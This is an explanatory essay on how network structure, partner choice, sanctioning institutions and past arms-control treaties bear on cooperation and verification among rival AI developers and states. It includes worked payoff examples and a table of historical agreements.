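Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, studied players who can't change their partners. Each player has *k* neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost *c* for every neighbour, and each neighbour gains *b*. A defector pays nothing but still gains from any cooperators next to it. Now and then a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with better odds for those that earn more. Selection favours cooperation roughly when

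*b*/*c* > *k*.

Suppose sharing a safety finding with a partner lowers a company's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Selection favours sharing if the companies form a ring, where each has two neighbours, but not if they form a grid where each has four, because the ratio of gain to loss, 3, must exceed the number of neighbours.

The reason is that cooperators form clusters. When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. This extra neighbour adds 3 to its payoff, but it loses 1 for each of its own neighbours. With two neighbours in the ring, its payoff is 1 higher than the defector's, and with four on the grid, it is 1 lower. When cooperation spreads because cooperators mostly meet each other, the effect is called *network reciprocity*.

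Here, "favours" means only that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the whole population than it would be by luck. In a population of 100, its chance by luck alone is 1 percent, so cooperation can be favoured and still usually fail.

The rule also assumes that the population is much larger than *k* and that the game has only a small effect on who succeeds. The threshold depends on how strategies spread. If players compare themselves with their neighbours and may keep their own strategy, *b*/*c* has to exceed *k* + 2. Selection never favours cooperation if a successful player reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, or if everyone has a tie to everyone else. Five AI developers that all compete with each other are close to this last case, so a fixed network would do little to sustain cooperation among them.

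However, some ties matter more than others, as when a company has thirty partners but depends on two of them. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, therefore use an "effective degree", a measure of a player's number of neighbours that accounts for the strength of each tie. How often each player revises their strategy also matters. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the threshold for *b*/*c* is about the average number of ties if everyone revises their strategy equally often, and lower if the best-connected players revise theirs less often. A large cloud provider that keeps the same policy for years could thus make cooperation easier among its customers.

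### What changes when players can leave?

Many real networks have far too many ties per member for the rule to explain cooperation in them. Film actors, for example, have an average of 30 co-stars, so the benefit of cooperating would have to be more than 30 times the cost. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) asked whether cooperation could survive in such networks if individuals were free to drop bad partners.

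The simulation starts with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, who have 30 partners each. Players then update their strategies and their ties in random order. To update its strategy, a player compares its total payoff with a partner's and may copy the partner's strategy, and it is more likely to do so if the partner earns more. To update its ties, a player with a defecting partner tries to move that tie to one of the defector's other partners. If the player is a cooperator, the defector tries to keep the tie, and whichever of the two earns more is more likely to succeed.

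The result depends on the ratio

*W* = (time scale of strategy change) / (time scale of tie change).

*W* is the number of tie updates for every strategy update. When *W* is 0, ties never change and defectors take over. When *b*/*c* is 2 and each player has 30 partners, cooperators eliminate the defectors once *W* is above about 4. At that rate, a company that reconsiders its safety policy once a year would have to reconsider one of its partnerships about every three months.

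Ties must change quickly because a defector can lose many partners and still earn more than a cooperator. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, a cooperator with 30 cooperating partners earns 30. A defector earns as much with only 15, so if it also starts with 30, players do better to copy it until half of them have left. If players copy faster than they leave, the defector's partners become defectors before they can find each other.

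The critical value of *W* rises with the number of partners, because there are more ties to change. It also rises when payoffs more strongly influence whom players copy. In an AI race with a decisive prize, payoffs would almost entirely determine whom players copy, so ties would have to change faster than in a contest over ordinary sales.

Defectors can also become quicker to change ties. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, let players' willingness to cut ties evolve together with their strategies, which led to an arms race between cooperators and defectors over how fast they could cut them. A developer that expects its cloud provider to drop it for defecting can likewise arrange a replacement first.

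The figure of 4 comes from this simulation and is not a target for regulators. Santos and colleagues confirmed their results only for populations above 500, although the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* reports that choosing one's partners can sustain cooperation in small populations as well. Players in the simulation also know immediately who has defected, whereas a real company has to notice a breach, decide to leave and find another partner. If developers revise their safety policies with every new model, say every three months, and need a year to replace a partner that has cheated, *W* is 0.25. The critical value is also based on which side wins in the end, after up to 100 million generations, and a race to AGI might finish long before the outcome settles.

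### How soon do people join a group that punishes?

Players can also choose their partners indirectly, by choosing which rules to live under. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which 84 people, in seven groups of 12, chose in each of 30 rounds between a community with a sanctioning institution and one without. The rules for contributing, punishing and rewarding were the same as in the public goods game that Llama and o1-mini played, and each player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute.

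| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players in round 1 | 37% | 63% |
| Average earnings before round 5 | 36.7 tokens | 42.6 tokens |
| Average earnings after round 5 | 47.1 tokens | 41.4 tokens |
| Share of players in round 30 | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution in round 30 | 19.3 tokens | 3.2 tokens |

The sanctioning community was poorer at first because its members spent tokens to punish free riders, who lost three tokens for each one spent. Later, the threat of punishment was enough, and members rarely had to carry it out. On these averages, someone who joined at the start lost about 6 tokens a round and then gained about 6 a round, so they came out ahead only around round 10. If the game had ended after five rounds, the people who stayed out would have done better.

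Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories reproduced all the main results. In Oxford, only 64 percent of players had chosen sanctions by the last round. In that round, members of the sanctioning community in Oxford and Warsaw did not earn significantly more than the others. In Valencia, the sanctioning community became significantly more profitable only after round 10. The costly early phase can therefore last twice as long under the same rules.

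In *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, Gürerk (2007) told some players how an earlier group had fared with punishment but no rewards. These players joined the punishing community more readily, reached full cooperation sooner and lost less to punishment. In a community that could only reward, contributors mostly rewarded each other and cooperation declined. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, sanctions worked quickly and with little punishment when players could also agree on how people ought to behave. When they couldn't, having an elected judge punish people worked better than letting members punish each other.

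AI developers could agree beforehand on what counts as a breach, but they have no earlier race to AGI to study. A developer that stays outside an agreement can also build a lead over its members in the early rounds, when they give up the most. The experiment didn't have this danger, because people who stayed in the community without sanctions couldn't harm those who had left it.

### Could a few players steer the rest?

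If most rivals won't join at first, a minority with fixed rules might still influence them. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, placed automated agents at random in a fixed network of players who copy their more successful neighbours. The agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the long run cooperators outnumber defectors if the agents' share of the network exceeds

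((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

The minimum is 11 percent when *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and each agent has four neighbours, the case in which sharing failed on the grid. Even agents that do nothing would help if they filled a third of the network, because they would separate cooperators from the defectors who exploit them.

In a simulation with 800 places and a slightly larger benefit, cooperation peaked when agents filled 40 to 50 percent of the network. Adding more agents reduced it because they also kept cooperators apart. In AI development, the agents' counterparts might be public laboratories or suppliers that deal generously only with developers who follow a safety standard. Fu and colleagues had no human subjects and averaged each simulation over four billion time steps, so the minimum share of agents they found does not show whether cooperation would arrive in time.

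The position of such players may matter as much as their number. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the race between SAFE and UNSAFE developers on several kinds of network. On a grid where each developer races against four neighbours, the results were almost the same as when everyone races against everyone else. On *scale-free* networks, in which a few hubs have many ties and most players have few, UNSAFE became less common at almost every level of risk, and the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear.

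The payoffs from the short race with a 60 percent risk of disaster suggest how this works. A hub with 20 SAFE neighbours earns 20 × 61 = 1,220 a round if it plays UNSAFE and 20 × 51 = 1,020 if it plays SAFE. But its neighbours have fewer ties and earn less, so they copy the hub. Once they all play UNSAFE, the hub's earnings fall to 20 × 31 = 620, while a SAFE hub that its neighbours copy keeps earning 1,020.

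Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers always play SAFE, starting with the best connected. In short races, committing these hubs sharply reduced UNSAFE play. In long races, committing only the largest hub, one developer out of a thousand, was usually enough to bring everyone to SAFE, even where the risk was so low that the developers would have earned more from UNSAFE.

All of this depends on the hubs' wealth. In the model, a developer with 20 ties takes part in 20 separate races and can win 20 prizes. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of ties, the advantage of scale-free networks almost vanished. The hubs resemble a company that sells different products in 20 markets, not one racing for a single decisive prize, which it can win only once however many ties it has. Regulating the best-connected developers may still be sensible, but this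 model is weak evidence that the rest would follow them in a race to AGI.

### The gap between old ties and new ones

In Santos and colleagues' simulation, a player who drops a tie immediately gets a new one of equal strength. Real arrangements can stop working months before their replacements take effect, and a defector can act during that gap.

Suppose A and B rely on their cloud provider to report suspicious use of its computers, then agree to have international inspectors do this instead. The provider disbands its monitoring team in January, but the inspectors can't start until October. For nine months nobody would catch a breach. If the hazard rate of an outright win is 1 a year, as in the earlier example, a lone defector has a 53 percent chance of winning before the inspectors start. That is more than twice the chance needed to tempt a player who values dominance at 9 a year.

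Unequal growth can do lasting damage to cooperation even if neither rival wins outright. Suppose A and B have equal resources in January and both want a new institution to carry out inspections. If A doubles its resources every four months and B every six, A is 68 percent larger than B by October. A may then refuse to let the inspectors in, or accept them only under rules that protect its lead. The plan can fail this way even if neither has changed its mind about the danger.

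A fixed starting date can itself encourage stockpiling. If the inspectors will limit chip purchases starting in October, both companies have a reason to buy as many chips as they can in September. The limit could remove that gain by counting every chip bought since the announcement, but it would not undo any model training that A had already completed with those chips.

The obvious protection is to keep the provider's monitoring team until the inspectors have shown they can do its work. This means paying for two sets of checks, and it may be hard to arrange because good staff leave a team that is about to close and the provider has little reason to replace them. A gap in monitoring can therefore open well before the old arrangement officially ends.

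### Partners that nobody can drop

Leaving a defector protects a player only if another partner is available and the defector can no longer harm that player. An AI race may meet neither condition.

If only one company makes the best chips, it can punish developers by refusing to sell to them, and they can't punish it by buying elsewhere. This makes the chip maker a powerful enforcer if it is willing to act. It may hesitate, because cutting off a developer would mean losing a large customer. The threat also works only until the developer has another source of chips, and carrying it out once gives the developer a strong reason to create one.

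More suppliers make it easier for A to leave a bad one, but they also make it harder to isolate A, because A needs only one that will accept it. If A could rent from any of four cloud providers, and each is independently 90 percent likely to turn a defector away, the chance that all four refuse is only 66 percent.

A superpower is even harder to isolate. Other countries can stop selling to it and sharing research with it, but it can continue with its own companies, energy and chips. If it loses control of an AI system or gains a decisive strategic advantage, countries that have cut every tie with it will suffer too. The United States and China also can't replace each other as partners, because neither has another rival of similar strength. If each drops the other, the result is mutual defection, which the threat to leave was meant to prevent.

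## How long did past arms races take to produce limits?

The United States and China can't swap each other for other partners, and neither could Britain and Germany before 1914 or the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945. Some of these rivals agreed to limit their weapons and others never did. The table below compares ten attempts at limits, nine of them military. It dates the first warning to the year when a prominent official, scientist or government called attention to the danger. Working verification begins when the parties can check each other's compliance, with or without inspectors.

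| Episode | First warning | First serious talks | Agreement | Working verification | Later breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German naval race | 1902 | 1909 | None | – | – |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1920 | 1921 | 1922 | 1922, without inspectors | Small excesses; Japan left in 1936 |
| International control of atomic energy (Baruch Plan) | 1944 | 1946 | None | – | – |
| Partial nuclear test ban | 1954 | 1958 | 1963 | 1963, from a distance | No major breach |
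| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1965 | 1968 | 1972 | Iraq, discovered in 1991 |
| Strategic missiles (SALT I) | 1964 | 1969 | 1972 | 1972, by satellite | Soviet radar, discovered in 1983 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925 | 1969 | 1972 | None | Soviet programme, from about 1973 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF Treaty) | 1977 | 1980 | 1987 | 1988 | Russian missile, alleged in 2014 |
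| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1899 | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | Syria, from 2014 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1974 | 1982 | 1987 | 1989 | Illegal production, from about 2012 |

In the eight cases that ended in agreement, the median time to signature was ten years from the first warning and four years from the first serious talks. Verification that relied on inspectors or national reports began one to four years after signature.

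The dates, especially those of the first warnings, are partly a matter of judgement. Starting the chemical case in 1915, when armies first used poison gas on a large scale, would shorten it by 16 years but leave the median at ten. Counting only successes makes the wait look shorter than it was. Counting the two failures as longer waits than any success raises the medians to eleven and a half years and five years.

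### Two naval races

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge Britain's, and after 1906 both countries built dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship that made older ones obsolete. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss limits. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, but Britain refused because this would have left France exposed. The naval race slowed soon afterwards because Germany needed the money for its army. The two countries went to war in 1914 without signing a naval treaty.

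In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the battleships he wanted the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap. Less than three months later, five powers signed a treaty that limited their largest warships. The American, British and Japanese shares were in the ratio 5:5:3.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why nobody needed inspectors. A large warship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could report it long before it was ready to fight. The British Admiralty admitted that spies might miss a small excess in a ship's weight but didn't think this mattered much. Rivals could therefore respond to cheating in much less time than a cheat needed to gain an advantage.

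German dreadnoughts had been just as easy to count in 1912, so visibility alone can't explain the treaty of 1922. Weisiger (2024) points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that rivals must be willing to negotiate before it matters whether they can enforce an agreement. By 1921 the powers had been through a world war, and neither Britain nor Japan could afford to outbuild the United States. Germany in 1912 had also wanted something from Britain unrelated to ships.

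The Washington treaty shifted some of the competition to building cruisers, which were small enough to escape its limit on numbers, and the powers needed another treaty in 1930 to restrict them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits at the end of 1936.

### Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began before anyone had built one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea from these meetings to its defeat at the end of 1946.

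The most detailed version came from an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal in March 1946. The committee thought inspecting national nuclear programmes would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

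The financier Bernard Baruch turned this into the official American proposal. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His version removed the great powers' veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It also called for a survey of Soviet resources at the start, but the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Americans could therefore learn where Soviet uranium and facilities were and then withdraw, having given up very little.

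Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan with the opposite order, so each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any at the time. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violators under its own laws.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. By then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and both had continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks.

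Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because they had too few soldiers to defend Europe without it. A fair bargain might have been easier to find if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, but because they were not, any order of steps favoured one of them.

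*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that writers on AI have concluded from this that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it makes one country's lead permanent. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single world monopoly. Later events support this. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, but in 1957 governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which later did the inspections for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

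### Why did the American monopoly not become dominance?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The US had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for those four years, and some influential people wanted to use that monopoly before it ended. They included several American generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

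But a monopoly on the bomb was not a decisive strategic advantage. The Americans had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, with too few trained crews and suitable aircraft. They didn't know where many of the Soviet facilities were. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response to an attack, and American planners expected such a war to kill millions. The American public also wanted its soldiers home. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, found that the bomb didn't help him in negotiations, which was one reason he began to support international control.

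The Americans also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought that Soviet industry was too backward and that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. One American war plan assumed that the US monopoly on the bomb would probably last until 1956. However, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

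Groves himself helped the Soviets build a bomb sooner. In August 1945 he supported publishing an official account of how the bomb worked, because he believed it would be of little use to them. They translated it and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet spies inside the project supplied much more information.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that good intelligence about Soviet progress might have made a preventive American attack more likely. This fits Fearon's account of preventive war, in which a declining side fights because it expects its rival to become stronger. The Americans thought Soviet gains were too far off to require action. Better monitoring can make an agreement possible, but without one, the leading side may learn from it that its lead is ending and where to strike.

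### Inspection that reveals too much

Arms control is rare, and Coe and Vaynman think one common explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state could remove this fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked. They argue that states seldom do this because inspectors who can find forbidden weapons also learn things that would help in a war. A workable deal must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

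In their model, one state, A, monitors another, B. Suppose B can invest in a secret weapon at a cost of 1 a month, with a 5 percent chance of success each month, and success is worth 100 more to B than being caught. Without a deal, A would attack or build up its own arms. A deal avoids this and saves the two sides 20 in total, which they can divide. For simplicity, this example ignores the discount on later payoffs.

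B's temptation to cheat for a month is 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4. If B cheats, A will withdraw B's reward when the weapon appears or when monitors detect the attempt. Let *t* be the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If B receives as much of the 20 as A can afford to offer, the deal deters cheating when

(0.05 + 0.95*t*) × 20 ≥ 4.

Monitoring therefore has to detect at least 16 percent of attempts each month. If the weapon is worth 300 instead of 100, the minimum rises to 68 percent.

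If spies and satellites can do this, the states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to open its territory, and A may learn enough to gain from attacking. B must receive at least 4 from the deal, because it could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which leaves at most 16 for A. If what the inspectors learn would make an attack worth more than 16 to A, no division of the 20 satisfies both sides. B will then refuse inspections even if it has nothing to hide.

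Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, some deal is always possible, even if the weapon would be decisive and A would respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, A is no worse off after a breach than if there had been no deal. But the model assumes that one round of arming is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success in the example were 50 percent a month, cheating would be worth 49 to B, more than the deal's total savings, and even perfect detection wouldn't deter B.

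Their clearest case is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the office that had hidden the weapons, which was also responsible for his personal safety. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusal as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

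Iraq did plan to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so American suspicion had some basis. But the case shows how refusing to open up can mislead a rival. It also shows why a neutral inspector, one possible way around the trade-off, is useful only if the inspected state trusts the inspector not to pass on what it learns.

Negotiators of the 1987 INF Treaty got past the same obstacle by settling for less intrusive inspections. Intermediate-range missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss, so the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Soviet officials refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed continuous inspection of a single factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing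 the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that some cheating might escape notice, but they expected to detect enough of it. The treaty took seven years from the first talks, and the two countries settled the inspection rules only at the end.

### Limits that could be checked from a distance

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, and a month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began serious talks in 1958 and stopped testing while the talks continued. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States soon followed.

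The talks stalled over underground tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought both countries close to nuclear war. The following July they took less than two weeks to negotiate a treaty that left out underground tests and banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect without inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race, since each superpower carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

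The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a different purpose, which was to stop more countries from joining the race. Ireland proposed the idea at the UN in 1958, and the superpowers negotiated seriously from 1965 to 1968. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance from challengers. This helps explain why two enemies could write a treaty that let both keep their bombs while most other countries gave up the right to build any.

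The treaty is one of the more successful in the table. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. But the treaty's inspectors at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq built a large secret programme elsewhere. The inspectors discovered its full size only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

SALT I, the first agreement to limit the superpowers' long-range missiles, came in 1972, eight years after a failed attempt. In 1964 President Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their missile forces and allow inspections to verify the freeze, though American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos well enough that neither side needed inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman credit this improvement for the agreement.

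In 1964 the Soviet Union was also far behind the United States, so a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. By the time talks began in November 1969, it had nearly caught up in land-based missiles. Near-parity and better satellites arrived together, so this one case can't show which mattered more.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements that seek disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side, and finds all three aims in the missile-defence treaty that the superpowers signed alongside the SALT I missile limits. A government may accept a limit because it expects the limit to hurt its rival more. This can speed up agreement, but it also gives the rival a reason to look for a way around the limit.

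### Bans on germs, gas and CFCs

The Biological Weapons Convention was quick to negotiate because it left out verification and had no inspectors. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, and governments signed the convention, a complete ban, three years later.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. By then the breach had lasted nearly 20 years. Inspectors for the table's other treaties, where there were any, started work within four years of signature.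 On that schedule, inspectors could have been checking this ban for most of the breach.

Inspectors might still have found little, because a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Adding inspections later was also difficult. The United States resisted routine inspections in the 1990s, largely to protect its own biodefence work, and rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe appeared even after the worst known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

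The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer and produced a much stronger institution. Governments had restricted the use of gas in 1899 and 1925, but they kept the right to store it. When talks began in 1980, the Soviet Union wanted inspections to be voluntary, and it softened its position only from the middle of the decade. Chemical companies helped to design and test inspections that would protect their trade secrets. Inspectors have worked under the convention since 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 but used chlorine as a weapon from 2014. Investigators found Syria responsible, but Russia protected it in the Security Council.

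Detecting a breach therefore does not guarantee that it will be punished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet radar in the table is an example. American satellites found it in 1983, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow it, and the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. The radar was never finished, so the slow response did the United States little harm. A six-year delay would matter far more if a violation could decide the race.

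The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and 24 countries signed the protocol in 1987. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits by then because it expected to sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

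Monitoring stations can measure CFCs in the air, so governments don't have to rely only on each other's reports. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about six years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about a year of the announcement.

### Rivals that were behind or absent

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared that Hitler would get one first. The German programme made little progress, and by mid-1942 its leaders had decided against an all-out effort. In November 1944 American investigators found documents in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the German programme was. The American project continued, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany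 surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned there was no German bomb to race against, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

An arms race can continue after the rival that prompted it is gone. Racing to build an atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, because the Americans couldn't know what Germany would do and being wrong could have been disastrous. Germany's defeat in 1945 removed that reason, but the United States still had a war with Japan to finish, and the huge organisation building the bomb was close to its goal.

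American fears of a missile gap began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, a new estimate, based partly on satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

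The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles even after correcting its estimate of the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union, humiliated over Cuba in 1962, responded with a vast programme of its own and had more land-based missiles than the United States by 1970. The mistaken estimate had helped to cause a real race, which continued because each side was now responding to what the other had actually built.

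These two episodes became famous because the racers built the weapons. People seldom remember races that didn't happen. Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb in the 1950s and gave up in the 1960s. In 1967 the superpowers, before either had put nuclear weapons in orbit, agreed not to do so. Studying only the famous races makes restraint look rarer than it is, though the weapons in the forgotten cases may also have offered less advantage.

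### Do arms races lead to war?

Researchers have counted disputes in which at least one state threatened or used force against another, and compared how often these became wars with and without an arms race beforehand. Miller (2025) reports the figures from studies by Michael Wallace, Paul Diehl and Susan Sample, and adds a new count of confrontations between rival states.

| Study | Became war after an arms race | Became war without one |
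|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result is the least reliable. He never published his measure of arms races, and he counted the many pairs of enemies in the two world wars as separate cases. Diehl's figures don't count these pairs separately, and they show a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* tested several measures and sets of disputes and found a significant link between arms races and escalation in all of them, even without the contested cases from the world wars. Miller found a similar difference with newer data but warns that the new measure of military build-ups is unfinished.

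A dispute seems roughly two and a half to three times as likely to become a war if it follows an arms race, although most such disputes still do not. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious, and the counts can't show which it is.

Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter enemies, of which 25 percent become wars, and 100 between milder rivals, of which 5 percent do. Arming has no effect on these rates, but bitter enemies have an arms race before 80 of their disputes and milder rivals before only 20. Then 21 percent of the 100 disputes with an arms race become wars (20 + 1), compared with 9 percent of the 100 without one (5 + 4). These are nearly the real figures, even though arms races cause no wars in this example.

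The counts also leave out rivals that armed without ever having a dispute, and including them would make arms races look safer. The counts are better evidence against the old claim that preparing for war preserves peace. If build-ups reliably deterred war, fewer wars should follow them, unless states build up mainly when the danger is already very high.

### What made agreement quicker?

Crises sometimes helped produce limits. The Cuban missile crisis came nine months before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the discovery of the ozone hole came two years before the Montreal Protocol. Both events frightened governments on all sides, and in both cases negotiators had already worked on the subject for years and had proposals ready. A crisis that sets rivals against each other can delay limits instead. The superpowers had planned to start the SALT talks in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia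 delayed them by more than a year.

Equal strength may matter less than whether the weaker side thinks it can do better by waiting. Parity made SALT I easier and its absence hurt the Baruch Plan, but Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, and most countries accepted the openly unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1946 the Soviet Union expected to have its own bomb in a few years, so promising not to build one would have meant giving up a great deal.

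Talks were shorter when weapons were easy to observe, because negotiators could leave out inspections. But the resulting limits covered what was easy to see instead of what was most dangerous. Having few governments involved also helped, since two or three could settle the main terms of most of the nuclear treaties. Still, the talks of 1912 and 1946 failed even though only two governments really mattered in each.

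Eight successes and two failures are too few cases to separate these influences statistically. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise treat the early nuclear years as a single case, and study how officials formed beliefs and made decisions rather than drawing a general law from the outcome.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Warships are easy to monitor because they are large and look nothing like merchant ships. Coe and Vaynman note that cyber weapons would be much harder to limit because they are easy to hide and resemble civilian software. The same is true of AI software. Governments can watch each other cut up missiles, but a developer that deletes a model may have kept a copy. Data centres are easier to see, though a satellite photograph can't show whether the chips inside are training a weapon or answering customers' questions. Verification methods for AI would have to provide the kind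 of information that spies and satellites provided about battleships and missile silos.

States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and earn money from it. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to restrict for this reason and because it is already used throughout the economy. The closest precedent in the table is the Montreal Protocol, under which companies gave up a profitable product. But DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs that did the same job. An AI developer that gives up a more capable model has no safer, equally valuable product to replace it unless safety research provides one.

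Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country is sure it can retaliate after any attack, so it can accept a limit without much fear. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would similarly stop adding much. A country that is behind by a fixed amount may therefore have more to lose from a small breach of a limit than the Soviet Union had in 1972.

Some differences from the early nuclear race make agreement on AI easier. Today's great powers know more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did in 1946, and their interests conflict less completely. As long as leads in AI remain short, none of them has to negotiate while another holds a monopoly.

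The greatest difficulty may be speed. During the two and a half years of the SALT talks, the United States began putting several warheads on each missile. The agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, whose number kept rising. If the methods for building AI change within months, a treaty that takes as long to negotiate as SALT did could limit something that no longer determines who is ahead.

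## Have AI developers slowed down when their rivals did not?

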